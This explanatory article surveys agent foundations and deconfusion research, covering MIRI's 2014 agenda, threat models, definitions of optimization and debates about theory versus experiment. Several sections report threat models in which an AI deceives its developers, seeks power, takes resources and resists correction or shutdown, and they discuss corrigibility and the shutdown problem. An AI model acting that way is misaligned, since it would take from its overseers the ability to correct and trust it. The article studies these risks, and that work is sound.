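# Deconfusion and agent foundations: alignment research that starts from concepts instead of specific threats

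## Background: threat models and research that does without one

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of agents: how a system reasons, how it decides, and what it means for it to have a goal. It is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue goals that are good for people. The research programme began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set out a technical agenda in 2014. Most of the problems in that agenda are mathematical or philosophical, and hardly any concern an AI system that existed at the time. Defenders say the aim is deconfusion, which means making it possible to think and speak about a topic without repeatedly falling into nonsense. Critics doubt that the work has much to offer engineers whose systems come from a training process the theory does not describe.

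### Alignment, deep learning and utility

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the text of the MIRI agenda, call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, instead call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) A system that faithfully serves a malicious developer would not be aligned under the first definition, but it would not count as misaligned under the second.

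Nearly all leading AI systems today are deep learning systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such a system passes data through layers of connected units, and that the strengths of the connections, called weights, shape the output. Engineers train the system instead of setting the weights by hand. Training adjusts the weights to make a cost function, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, as small as possible. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a network that tells dogs from cats. The network receives a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels as a list of 30,000 numbers and has to output 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat.

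The standard method of training is gradient descent. At each step, the training program works out how the cost would change if each weight moved a little, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. The weights θ become θ − η∇C(θ), where C is the cost, ∇C is the list of its slopes (one for each weight) and η is the step size. The developer chooses the data and the cost function but never writes a goal into the finished network. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that systems trained this way could learn goals that conflict with human interests while still looking aligned.

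The theory of rational choice starts instead from the goal. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and always picks the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. If an agent's utility equals the number of dollars, the lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.3 × 300 = 180, so the agent prefers it to a sure $175. If its utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the lottery's expected utility is about 13.0 and the utility of a sure $175 is about 13.2, so the agent takes the sure money. Much of agent foundations concerns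 idealized agents of roughly this kind. Researchers disagree about how closely a network produced by gradient descent resembles one.

### Working backwards from a failure story

A threat model is a specific, step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. *Threat Models (AI)*, a wiki entry by Dougherty and Pfau on a discussion site for alignment researchers, defines it as a story of how a particular risk plays out. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides the story into a development model, which covers how people come to build AGI, and a risk model, which covers how AGI then leads to an existential catastrophe.

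In his own example, the development model is that developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until the networks have general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have a large effect on the world, but it no longer does what people want.

A researcher who finds this plausible can derive projects from it, each meant to prevent one step in the chain of events. If the problem is that the network adapts in the wrong direction, the researcher can train it on a better objective, look inside it to check that it learned the right concepts, or search for situations in which it adapts badly and train on those. The researcher can also choose data and architectures that favour the right kind of generalization, or detect unfamiliar situations and make the system fall back on a safe default.

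Shah's slides also cover stories that contain only half of a threat model. In one, AGI will be a utility maximizer whose plans will include gaining power and resources and staying in operation. Researchers can easily think of remedies, such as building systems that optimize only mildly or having them learn the right utility function from human behaviour. But the story includes no account of how anyone would come to build a utility maximizer, so Shah finds no way to estimate how likely it is. Another story is only that AGI will grow out of language models. This is a plausible development model, but it includes no account of what goes wrong, so researchers have nothing to fix.

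DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, published in November 2022, gives a more detailed example, a threat model that members of the company's safety team agreed on after reviewing the published ones. In it, developers scale up deep learning models and refine them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. Some of the feedback rewards the wrong behaviour, which the team calls specification gaming. The system also suffers from goal misgeneralization: in situations unlike its training, it remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. It comes to plan towards such a goal and seeks power, because power gives it more options. Its developers do not notice, since the system deceives them and its inner workings are hard to read, and people in important positions fail to respond adequately to early warnings. The team did this work to help find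 and rank alignment projects, and the companion *Threat Model Literature Review* weighs the strengths and weaknesses of each published threat model by what it contributes to that aim.

AI companies now do something similar as part of their risk management. For misuse, Shah and colleagues start with plausible ways a particular kind of attacker could use an AI system to do severe harm. From these they derive the capabilities the attacker would need, then tasks to measure those capabilities, then a threshold at which protective measures become necessary. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

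### Working on what many failures have in common

Threat-agnostic research is meant to help against many failure scenarios and is chosen without committing to one of them. Soares and Fallenstein chose this approach in 2014 because nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system. They thought it difficult, if not impossible, to begin most of the work of aligning real systems in advance. They thought they could study the problems that would face "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether such systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred.

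They did have a failure in mind. Their agenda opens with an argument that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligent system, one smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, would therefore by default have reasons to take resources that people use, to deceive its operators and to resist correction. In Shah's terms, this is a risk model without a development model, because the agenda leaves open how people will build the system and which particular mistake will give it the wrong goal. The two ways of choosing research therefore differ only in how much of the threat scenario a researcher specifies before picking a problem.

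A project based on one threat story may lose its value if events go differently, while a project that assumes very little may be too general to change anything in an actual system. Timing matters too. Shah and colleagues, weighing the options for DeepMind, grant that some approaches could give more robust and more general theoretical guarantees, but find it unclear that these will be ready in time. Other approaches are empirical and ad hoc, with rough edges, but available sooner. Since they consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, they concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way companies train models now. This narrows their scope, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence, where Soares and Fallenstein began, to future work.

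Expert opinion leans the same way in the one survey that ranks technical research areas. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. The ten highest-ranked areas favour practical evaluation and monitoring over theory, and six of them concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. This is weak evidence against foundational work, because only 53 of 515 invited researchers answered and four of the top five areas had just three or four ratings each. More importantly, the survey defined tractability as what an extra $10 million could achieve within two years, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge puts slower research at a disadvantage.

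### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein organize their agenda around three challenges. The first is to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given. The second is to specify goals that are in fact beneficial. The third is to ensure that the agent cooperates with its programmers while they correct it, because early designs will contain mistakes.

The problems under these headings had to meet four criteria. Each had to allow progress right away and be one that few others were studying. The agenda omits program verification, which Soares and Fallenstein consider crucial, because an active community already works on it. The solution had to help with aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent systems in general. Finally, the problem had to be one that people could not safely hand over to an AI system, since a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers is a poor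 choice to design systems without that incentive.

The challenge of reliability yielded the most open problems, and the part of the agenda devoted to it goes by the name of highly reliable agent design (HRAD). This part seeks a principled description of how an agent should reason and decide, under four topics:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a physical world, and pursue goals in it, when the agent is itself a piece of that world.
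- Decision theory: what makes one action the best available, given that the agent will take only one of its options and the others never happen.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason well about facts that follow from what one knows but are too costly to work out, such as where a ball will leave a complicated machine whose design one knows completely.
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how an agent can have well-founded confidence in a successor that is smarter than itself, and whose every move it therefore cannot compute in advance.

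Research on tolerance of human error, a separate topic, centers on corrigibility, the property of an agent that reasons as if it might be flawed and so lets its programmers correct it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a toy version called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to keep others from pressing it. They regarded the best available idea, making the agent indifferent to the button, as only a partial solution. They also argue that penalizing deception would not solve the problem, because an agent could satisfy the technical definition of honesty and still get its way.

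The last topic is value specification. A system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because its operators meant "without doing anything bad" but never wrote it down. Nobody can write down every such condition, so Soares and Fallenstein propose that the system learn its values from data, and show how this could fail. If the examples labelled good all contain happy people, the simplest rule that fits them may be that people value human-shaped things that imitate happiness, and a system that learned this rule might build simple animatronic figures. They therefore want methods that let a system notice what its examples leave ambiguous and ask its operators about it.

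Five years later, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reorganized most of this material around a single idea. Standard theories of rational action treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controller. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, and can reason about and change itself. The paper traces four subproblems to this situation, three of which cover earlier topics. Decision theory keeps its name. Embedded world-models combines logical uncertainty with the study of realistic world-models. Robust delegation combines Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning, and is the problem of creating a more intelligent successor that will not use its intelligence against its maker.

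Subsystem alignment is the main addition. A process that searches a rich enough space of possible solutions may find one that is itself a searcher with a different objective, and Demski and Garrabrant ask how to prevent that. Of the four subproblems, this one bears most obviously on deep learning, because gradient descent is such a search. The label "agent foundations" now covers both the 2014 agenda and the work on embedded agency.

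Arguments about this research mostly concern two questions. The first is whether people have to be clear about what agents, goals and optimization are before they can make powerful AI safe, or whether they can make it safe by testing systems and fixing what fails. The second is whether the research produced anything that people who work on deep learning could use.

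## What deconfusion is, shown on the concept of optimization

The term "deconfusion" comes from an update on MIRI's strategy by Nate Soares (2018), then the institute's executive director. He used it to mean the ability to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He needed the word to explain why an institute that expected AI to cause a catastrophe spent its time on mathematics with no engineering use. In the same update, Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, admits that without this concept the institute's efforts would seem "mostly inane" to her.

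### Infinity, electromagnetism and AI risk

At ten, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, Soares was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and other mathematicians had developed since 1700.

Cantor treated two collections as equal in size if their members pair off one to one. By this definition, adding eight new objects to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on does not make the collection bigger, because the new objects can pair with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number n with n + 8. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. Removing every number from the original collection leaves nothing, removing only those above 8 leaves eight, and removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many.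 The child's puzzle came from assuming that infinity obeys the ordinary rule for subtraction.

Soares's other cases come from physics and ancient mathematics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and invented a mathematical language that, as Soares tells it, expressed the same intuitions in three lines. Archimedes did useful work in what is now calculus, but he had no simple formal method to pass on. Soares argues that in both cases the field began to grow quickly only once people could communicate the ideas accurately. Soares himself, though no better a mathematician than Cantor, could learn from a book what Cantor had to discover.

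Soares thinks something similar has happened with the risks of AI. In 1998, people who discussed them went in circles, with remarks such as "we could just unplug it" or "the economy's already superintelligent". Now a 14-year-old can skip those arguments by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares adds that machine learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after its main proponents had become less confused. He may be right about the order, but machine learning also advanced a great deal in those years, which could explain the change just as well.

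### Understanding, definitions and theories

These examples combine three achievements that can occur separately: becoming less confused about a topic, writing down a formal definition, and building a precise theory from which others can derive further results. Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism without equations. *Superintelligence* may help its readers argue more coherently, although it is mostly ordinary prose. Maxwell's equations are a precise theory, because physicists could derive new facts from them, such as that electromagnetic waves travel at the speed of light. A formal definition may leave everyone as confused as before if it describes something other than the concept they were asking about.

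Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, draws a similar distinction in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021). A "handle", in his terms, is anything that makes a concept definite enough to examine, whether a formula, a list of examples or even a story. A "language" is a set of basic concepts from which people can build many handles, and he notes that the hard sciences call such languages theories. He also mentions translations, which connect a confusing topic to a field people already understand. Claude Shannon did this when he showed that Boolean logic describes electronic circuits.

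Shimi also lists signs of confusion. People may contradict themselves from one day to the next, or switch between meanings of a word without noticing. Their intuitions may cover only a few of the relevant cases, or vary too much to have a common core. Two people may disagree without ever finding the source of their disagreement. Sometimes the available vocabulary does not fit what people are trying to express. Ordinary ignorance does not count as confusion, because someone who has not yet read the textbook needs to study rather than do research. Shimi also does not count most work on a clearly stated problem, such as a proposed alignment method, as deconfusion.

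He insists that people always clarify a concept for some application, though he accepts plain curiosity as one. The application determines which version of the concept is the right one. Philosophers have long discussed replacing a vague concept with an exact one, which they call explication. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, call it the cornerstone of Rudolf Carnap's approach to scientific analysis. An exact concept is unlikely to teach anybody much if it copies every feature of the vague one, but it must stay close enough to answer the original question.

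### Optimization as hitting a small target

Soares says that he is confused too, and that if someone pressed him to explain what he means by "optimization", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. The concept matters for AI risk because, according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to strongly optimize their environment. Loosely, optimization is a process that steers a system into a small set of states that rank high by some ordering. This definition leaves open how small the set has to be, whose ordering counts, and what it means to steer.

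Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a way to put a number on it. Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, needs two inputs. One is an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a weighting of the outcomes, which in the simplest case gives each of them the same weight. He then adds up the weight of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates the result as a number of bits:

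optimization power = −log₂ (weight of the outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ weight of all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and a process reaches the 4th best. Four outcomes are at least as good, so the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2 to the eighth power, the process gets 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the share.

The number depends heavily on the two inputs. The event is the same in every row of this table, and only the way of ranking, dividing or weighting the outcomes differs.

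| Ordering and weighting | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4th best of 1,024, equal weights | 4/1,024 | 8 |
| The same ordering upside down | 1,021/1,024 | 0.004 |
| An ordering with this outcome at the top | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| An ordering with two ranks, "good" (256 outcomes, this one included) and "bad" | 256/1,024 | 2 |
| The original ordering, with each of the 1,020 worse outcomes divided into two | 4/2,044 | 9.0 |
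| The original ordering, where the best four together have a one in two chance of coming about anyway | 1/2 | 1 |
| The original ordering, where the best four together have a one in a million chance of coming about anyway | 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 |

An observer who picks the ordering after seeing the outcome can always rank that outcome highest, so even a stone that lies where it fell gets the maximum score. *Defining optimization* calls this the problem of trivial targets. Dovetail does not regard it as a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to deal with it. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page from the group, warns against mistaking an ordering of a system's states for the system's own preference.

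The weighting raises the question of what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from a default distribution, which can represent beliefs about what will happen if nobody acts. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests comparing an agent with a fixed reference agent, possibly one that does nothing. Either choice is reasonable, but the score then measures distance from a chosen baseline.

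An ordering also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next. If the best three of the 1,024 outcomes became a thousand times more valuable, the 4th best would still get 8 bits. And when outcomes lie on a continuous scale, the measure can become infinite. If the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, weighted equally, and lower is better, a result of 0.25 gets 2 bits and a result of 0.001 gets about 10. A result of exactly 0 gets infinitely many, as noted in a discussion of Alex Altair's draft introduction to optimization.

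### Optimization as recovery from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. The system includes both what does the optimizing and what it acts on. The definition doesn't require a preference ordering or an agent to hold one.

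One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by using gradient descent to minimize (x² − 2)². The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope from its current estimate. It starts at x = 1, where the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The estimates keep rising until they settle at 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 5 while the program is running, later steps bring it back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

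The program is still an optimizing system, but its basin of attraction is smaller than Flint claims. Flint takes it to include every number the computer can represent. It does contain the positive numbers up to about 15. But from an estimate of −1, the program moves to minus the square root of two. At 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate doesn't change. From 30, the next estimate is about −78, and after that the program overshoots further at every step.

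A group of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint also qualifies. If someone takes down a wall, the builders put it up again. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how well one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. The two are easy to separate for a robot that moves a vase and impossible to separate for a growing tree. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can do this to the robot, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. A tree is in between, since retargeting it would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

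Yudkowsky measures optimization by how improbable the result was, while Flint defines it by what the system would do after a disturbance, including disturbances that may never happen. So to apply Flint's definition, you need to know much more about how the system works than you can learn from where it ended up.

### Five test cases

On a cold day, a house with a heater and a thermostat set to 20 degrees is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. The temperature moves to about 20 degrees and returns there after someone opens a window. If every window is open in a blizzard, the heater cannot bring the temperature back, and the house has left the basin of attraction. To apply Yudkowsky's measure, we can rank temperatures by their distance from 20 degrees. If all temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees have equal weight, a house within half a degree of the target gets about 5.3 bits. If the baseline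 is instead a mild day on which an unheated house would be in that range half the time, the same result gets 1 bit.

Both approaches treat the thermostat as a modest case of optimization, and neither explains how it differs from an agent. A review posted under Flint's essay argues that the difference is learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A thermostat would fail in a house where the wiring made the heater come on whenever the thermostat switched it off, while an agent could find this out and adjust.

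Daniel Filan, whose cases Flint discusses, objected that some definitions would make a bottle cap an optimizer, because it keeps the water in a tiny fraction of the positions the water could otherwise take. This objection applies to Yudkowsky's formula. Suppose that without a cap each of 100 water molecules would be equally likely to be inside or outside, and that an ordering puts "all inside" at the top. The formula then assigns the capped bottle 100 bits of optimization. One could exclude the cap by requiring the ordering to belong to an agent, since a cap has no preferences, but this requires already knowing which things have preferences, which was part of what people hoped to learn.

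Flint answers that the capped bottle is not an optimizing system, because the target configurations, with all the water inside, are the same as the basin of attraction. A molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. This result matches intuition, but he sets no threshold for how much smaller than the basin the target has to be. For example, he discusses the drift of the whole universe towards disorder, where nearly all possible configurations are disordered, and concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is perhaps an extremely weak one.

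Filan also asked about the liver of a person who is working to make money and would earn nothing without it. If outcomes are ranked by bank balance and the baseline is the same person without a liver, the liver gets a high score for making money. Flint rejects the question because he sees the person and the surrounding economy as an optimizing system, with the liver as a necessary part. He compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

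That removes the absurd result, but makes the concept harder to apply to Demski and Garrabrant's problem of subsystem alignment, which is about parts of a system that carry out their own searches. Flint warns that questions of the form "is X an optimizer?" do not always have an answer, so a researcher who wants to ask this about one part of a neural network will need some further concept.

Soares sees no need to worry that Deep Blue or AlphaGo will take over the world, even on implausibly powerful computers, in part because these chess and Go programs reason only about a board. Yudkowsky's measure does not distinguish between a board and the wider world. If random moves would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, it assigns about 20 bits to a win, and the same to any equally improbable event in the world at large.

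Flint's notion of robustness comes closer. If someone moves a rook during the game, the program plays on from the new position and may still win, but it does nothing to get its power back if someone pulls the plug. It can recover from disturbances on the board but from hardly any elsewhere. But Soares wanted to know what it means for a system to reason about the real world. Ancient hunter-gatherers did this even though they believed the forest was full of spirits, while a chess program doesn't do it even though its model of the board is perfectly accurate. Neither definition covers what a system represents, so his question remains open.

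Flint classes a trained network that identifies faces in a single pass through its layers as an AI system but not an optimizing system. If someone changes a value in one of the middle layers, nothing in the network works to restore it, and the error affects the output. A computer training the network by gradient descent is an optimizing system, because it corrects for many changes made to the weights along the way. The finished network does count as optimizing under Yudkowsky's measure. If it picks the right person out of 1,000, it scores about 10 bits relative to a baseline of guessing.

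Whether something counts as an optimizing system also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A language model that writes a program, runs tests and revises the code until they pass may be part of an optimizing system, because it might well recreate a file that somebody deletes. The same model could also answer one question and stop. Flint's definition applies to the model together with its tools and files. It gives no way to tell whether the model's weights themselves encode a goal, which many people who worry about trained networks want to know.

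### Signs that confusion has fallen

Soares admits that for now, people have to judge the value of MIRI's results mostly through abstract arguments, supported only weakly by demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. Shimi is more optimistic and thinks deconfusion is easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research. People can ask whether any given handle fits the original intuitions and helps with the application. They may disagree about the answers, but they will at least be discussing a fixed object.

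One sign of progress would be agreement on hard cases. Flint's definition gives the expected answer for the bottle cap, but he knew the case when he wrote the essay, so its success there is weak evidence. Agreement on other cases is harder to find. A reviewer of Flint's essay notes, as Flint does, that his definition closely matches what mathematicians call an attractor. The reviewer adds that studying "optimization risks" in this sense would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from AI. Dovetail accepts that a ball rolling into a valley is optimizing and treats agents as the more interesting special case. According to *Defining optimization*, there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

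A better sign is that people can settle questions they could not settle before. Flint's essay does well by this measure, and its mistakes show this best. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit and it does not return to the old one. But near the end, he uses a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a repeating loop of target states. Any reader can apply his definition and see that the earlier passage is correct. Readers can use the same definition to catch his mistake about the program that computes the square root of two. Nobody could have caught either mistake while "optimization" was only a loose word.

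The last sign is that the understanding transfers to other people, which Soares stresses in his story about Cantor. The site that hosts Flint's essay lists dozens of later posts that link to it, including one on optimization in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid. So his vocabulary has spread, at least in one community, but some of the people who linked to the essay may have misunderstood it. A stricter test would be to give several readers a new case and see whether they independently reach the same verdict.

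### Formalizing too early

Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) warns against rushing to write down equations. A researcher tired of vague discussion makes up an ad hoc mathematical definition and then studies its properties. This feels like progress because mathematics offers reliable ways to check a proof, but the researcher may forget to check whether the definition still matches the idea they wanted to understand. Shimi says he did this with a definition of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its pursuing a goal, until a colleague pointed it out. The danger resembles Goodhart's law, by which a measure that stands in for a goal stops tracking it when someone optimizes the measure hard.

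Yudkowsky's formula shows how this can happen. One can calculate with it to any number of decimal places, and 100 bits is the correct result for the bottle cap. But all the difficult decisions are in choosing the ordering and the weighting, which the formula does not specify. Yudkowsky himself described the calculation as possible "at least in theory", once one has both.

Shimi's remedies are mostly habits. He advises researchers to distrust their certainty about a definition, imagine that the definition has failed, and look for the reason. He tested his own later definition by searching for cases in which it hardly distinguished a goal from its opposite. Researchers can also put off formal work for a while and collect examples of what does and does not fall under the concept, or build several simple models that contradict one another. He also suggests starting from a single application and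 working out what it requires of the concept. A commenter on the post adds that one application is not enough. He generally expects to need at least three, as different from each other as possible, and compares this to triangulating a point on a map.

Mathematicians can also go wrong by applying the standards of their own field. In Shimi's experience, most successful work of this kind needs only basic tools such as graphs and probability distributions. An elegant model that omits an important detail is worse than a clumsy one that includes it, and the most general version of a statement is rarely necessary. He thinks people from philosophy and the social sciences, who are often suspicious of formal models, should build more of them.

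### Research without experiments

Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) gives the most direct account of how such researchers work. Its full title calls the field "not really math, not really science". Unlike pure mathematics, the field studies something in the real world, namely agents. But its methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical, and Altair finds it hard even to think of an experiment relevant to his work. He reads mathematics books, thinks, and tries to state and prove theorems.

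His first reason is that powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build just for an experiment, while existing AI models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. His more fundamental reason is that he does not think the problem is a lack of data. Chemists needed experiments because everyday observation is compatible with countless theories of matter. With AI, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out what follows from them.

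Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. Alan Turing worked it out in the 1930s, and Altair doubts that Turing's 1936 paper depended on experiments. People also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. Altair concedes that some experience is necessary. Archimedes could not have found these results, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine. But Altair thinks that people today have seen enough examples of agents to develop a theory of them.

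The longest reply under the post comes from a commenter who finds all this deeply unsatisfying. He writes that experiments show whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything in reality, and that a researcher who runs none can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing. He considers the famous cases in which abstract mathematics later proved useful a biased sample, because people rarely talk about the far larger number that never did. Computation, he suggests, may be one of the few intuitive ideas that happen to have a neat formal theory. He also disputes that there is nothing to test. Humans are generally intelligent, language models are easy to experiment on, and a theory of agents ought to apply to at least one of them. He thinks researchers have to find out empirically how far either one behaves like an agent.

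Another participant defends the method by listing concepts that came from pure thought, such as Galileo's relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and adds that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic answers that such ideas became reliable because scientists then compared them with observations and discarded the ones that failed. This also applies to Soares's historical cases, since the notes that Maxwell turned into equations recorded Faraday's experiments. The example of Turing is uncertain too. Two commenters recall that he developed his theory to solve a problem in pure logic and turned to building machines later, whereas Altair had described him as trying to understand computation to build better computers.

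Altair replies that he does not count all contact with reality as experiment. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he plans to apply his theory once he has one. After a little over three years of work he does not have one yet, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. Another critic compares the field to string theory, which describes physics at scales that no experiment can reach, and asks for a testable prediction about a current or near-future system.

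One participant, for example, had predicted that large language models would do reasonably well at a task taken from Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The models had to pick up the patterns from their input alone, with no further training, and he says they apparently did. He describes the evidence for the underlying idea as very loose, but the example at least shows that this kind of theory can lead to an experiment.

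Flint's definition can also raise questions that require experiments. Thinking was enough to show that a bottle cap should not count as an optimizer. But to find out whether a language model with access to tools will get back on course after someone deletes its files, changes its instructions or cuts off one of its tools, researchers have to interfere with a running system and watch what it does.

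## The argument that conceptual clarity must come first

MIRI's leaders thought deconfusion had to come before other work on AI safety. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), Daniel Dewey reports their view that, without significant progress on many problems in highly reliable agent design (HRAD), an advanced AI system would very probably cause catastrophic harm. Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had strong reservations about MIRI's research. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD. The detailed versions did not persuade them and did not seem to capture what MIRI believed, so he used a simpler one instead.

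### Three premises and a conclusion

Dewey's version of the case goes as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once these become capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.

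It follows that designers who lack such a description are likely to make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe. They should therefore first understand deeply what they are doing, starting with that description. Dewey accepted much of this, including that some systems will pass a point after which nobody can intervene. But he doubted that HRAD would apply to the first advanced systems, and gave it about a 10% chance of being very helpful.

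He stresses that the case does not depend on any particular way AI could fail, or on matching each HRAD problem to a failure. As he understood it, the point was to protect against problems nobody has thought of yet. He compares HRAD to basic science, which people pursue because existing explanations don't satisfy them, and which has often uncovered important truths nobody could have predicted.

Soares replied under the post that he would put less emphasis on unknown problems, because MIRI often thought about kinds of failure that were easy to foresee. But his example was logical uncertainty, which he said MIRI did not study with a concrete failure in mind. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to handle logical uncertainty, and he expected that people would need a broad understanding of such reasoning to direct it at the right goals. Dewey was confused and asked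 which failures the work was supposed to address. Soares answered that HRAD should help "in a gestalt way" with many known failures and plausibly with unknown ones. For example, a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently) would help people understand the first AGI systems in general, giving them a better chance of dealing with deception, unstable goals and other problems.

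Soares added that MIRI would have different priorities if it expected a very different set of failures. So the argument depends on a view of how AI goes wrong, but not on any single scenario. This makes it hard to refute, since ruling out one failure leaves the others. It is also hard to confirm, because the research can count as a success without making any particular problem solvable.

### The rocket analogy

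*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known defence of this position. It is set in a world with aeroplanes and cannons but without calculus or Newton's theory of gravity. Alfonso expects engineers to reach the Moon by pointing a "spaceplane" at it and steering. Beth, of the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that nobody can describe a path from the Earth to the Moon, even in a simplified world without air.

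Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso finds this absurd, since nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees that nobody will, but she studies cannons because mathematicians already know how to describe them, and because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy.

Newton's theory makes it easy to calculate how fast a cannonball would have to travel to orbit the Earth. A falling object drops about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away from a straight line by the same 4.9 metres over a distance of about 7.9 kilometres. Without air, a cannonball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second would therefore keep falling without getting any closer to the ground. Gunners don't need this result, but the same theory also describes the path of a spacecraft.

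Beth calls this the "tiling positions" problem, after MIRI's tiling agents problem, which is about agents that build successors they can trust. Her institute also works on adding up ever larger numbers of ever smaller vectors. Alfonso can't see what this has to do with rockets, but the reader recognizes the beginnings of calculus.

The dialogue is a good answer to the complaint that MIRI's idealized agents do not resemble real AI systems. People who cannot solve a problem with most of its difficulties removed probably cannot solve the full problem either. Beth doesn't expect proofs to make anyone certain, but if engineers can prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, they can add steering jets and have some chance of getting there in reality. Other people can also show that a precise claim about a simplified rocket is wrong, while Alfonso can always answer an objection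 by saying that his rocket won't do that.

Some of the argument depends on numbers that Beth gives no evidence for. She thinks a plan that only seems like it might work has roughly a 0% chance of landing on the Moon, while one that seems certain to work in good conditions might deserve 85%. If half-understood plans succeeded even 20% of the time, trying several and improving the best one would make much more sense. The reader also knows that Newton's theory exists and that Beth is on the right track, whereas AI researchers don't know whether a similarly compact theory of agents exists. Beth admits that the cannonball may turn out not to matter.

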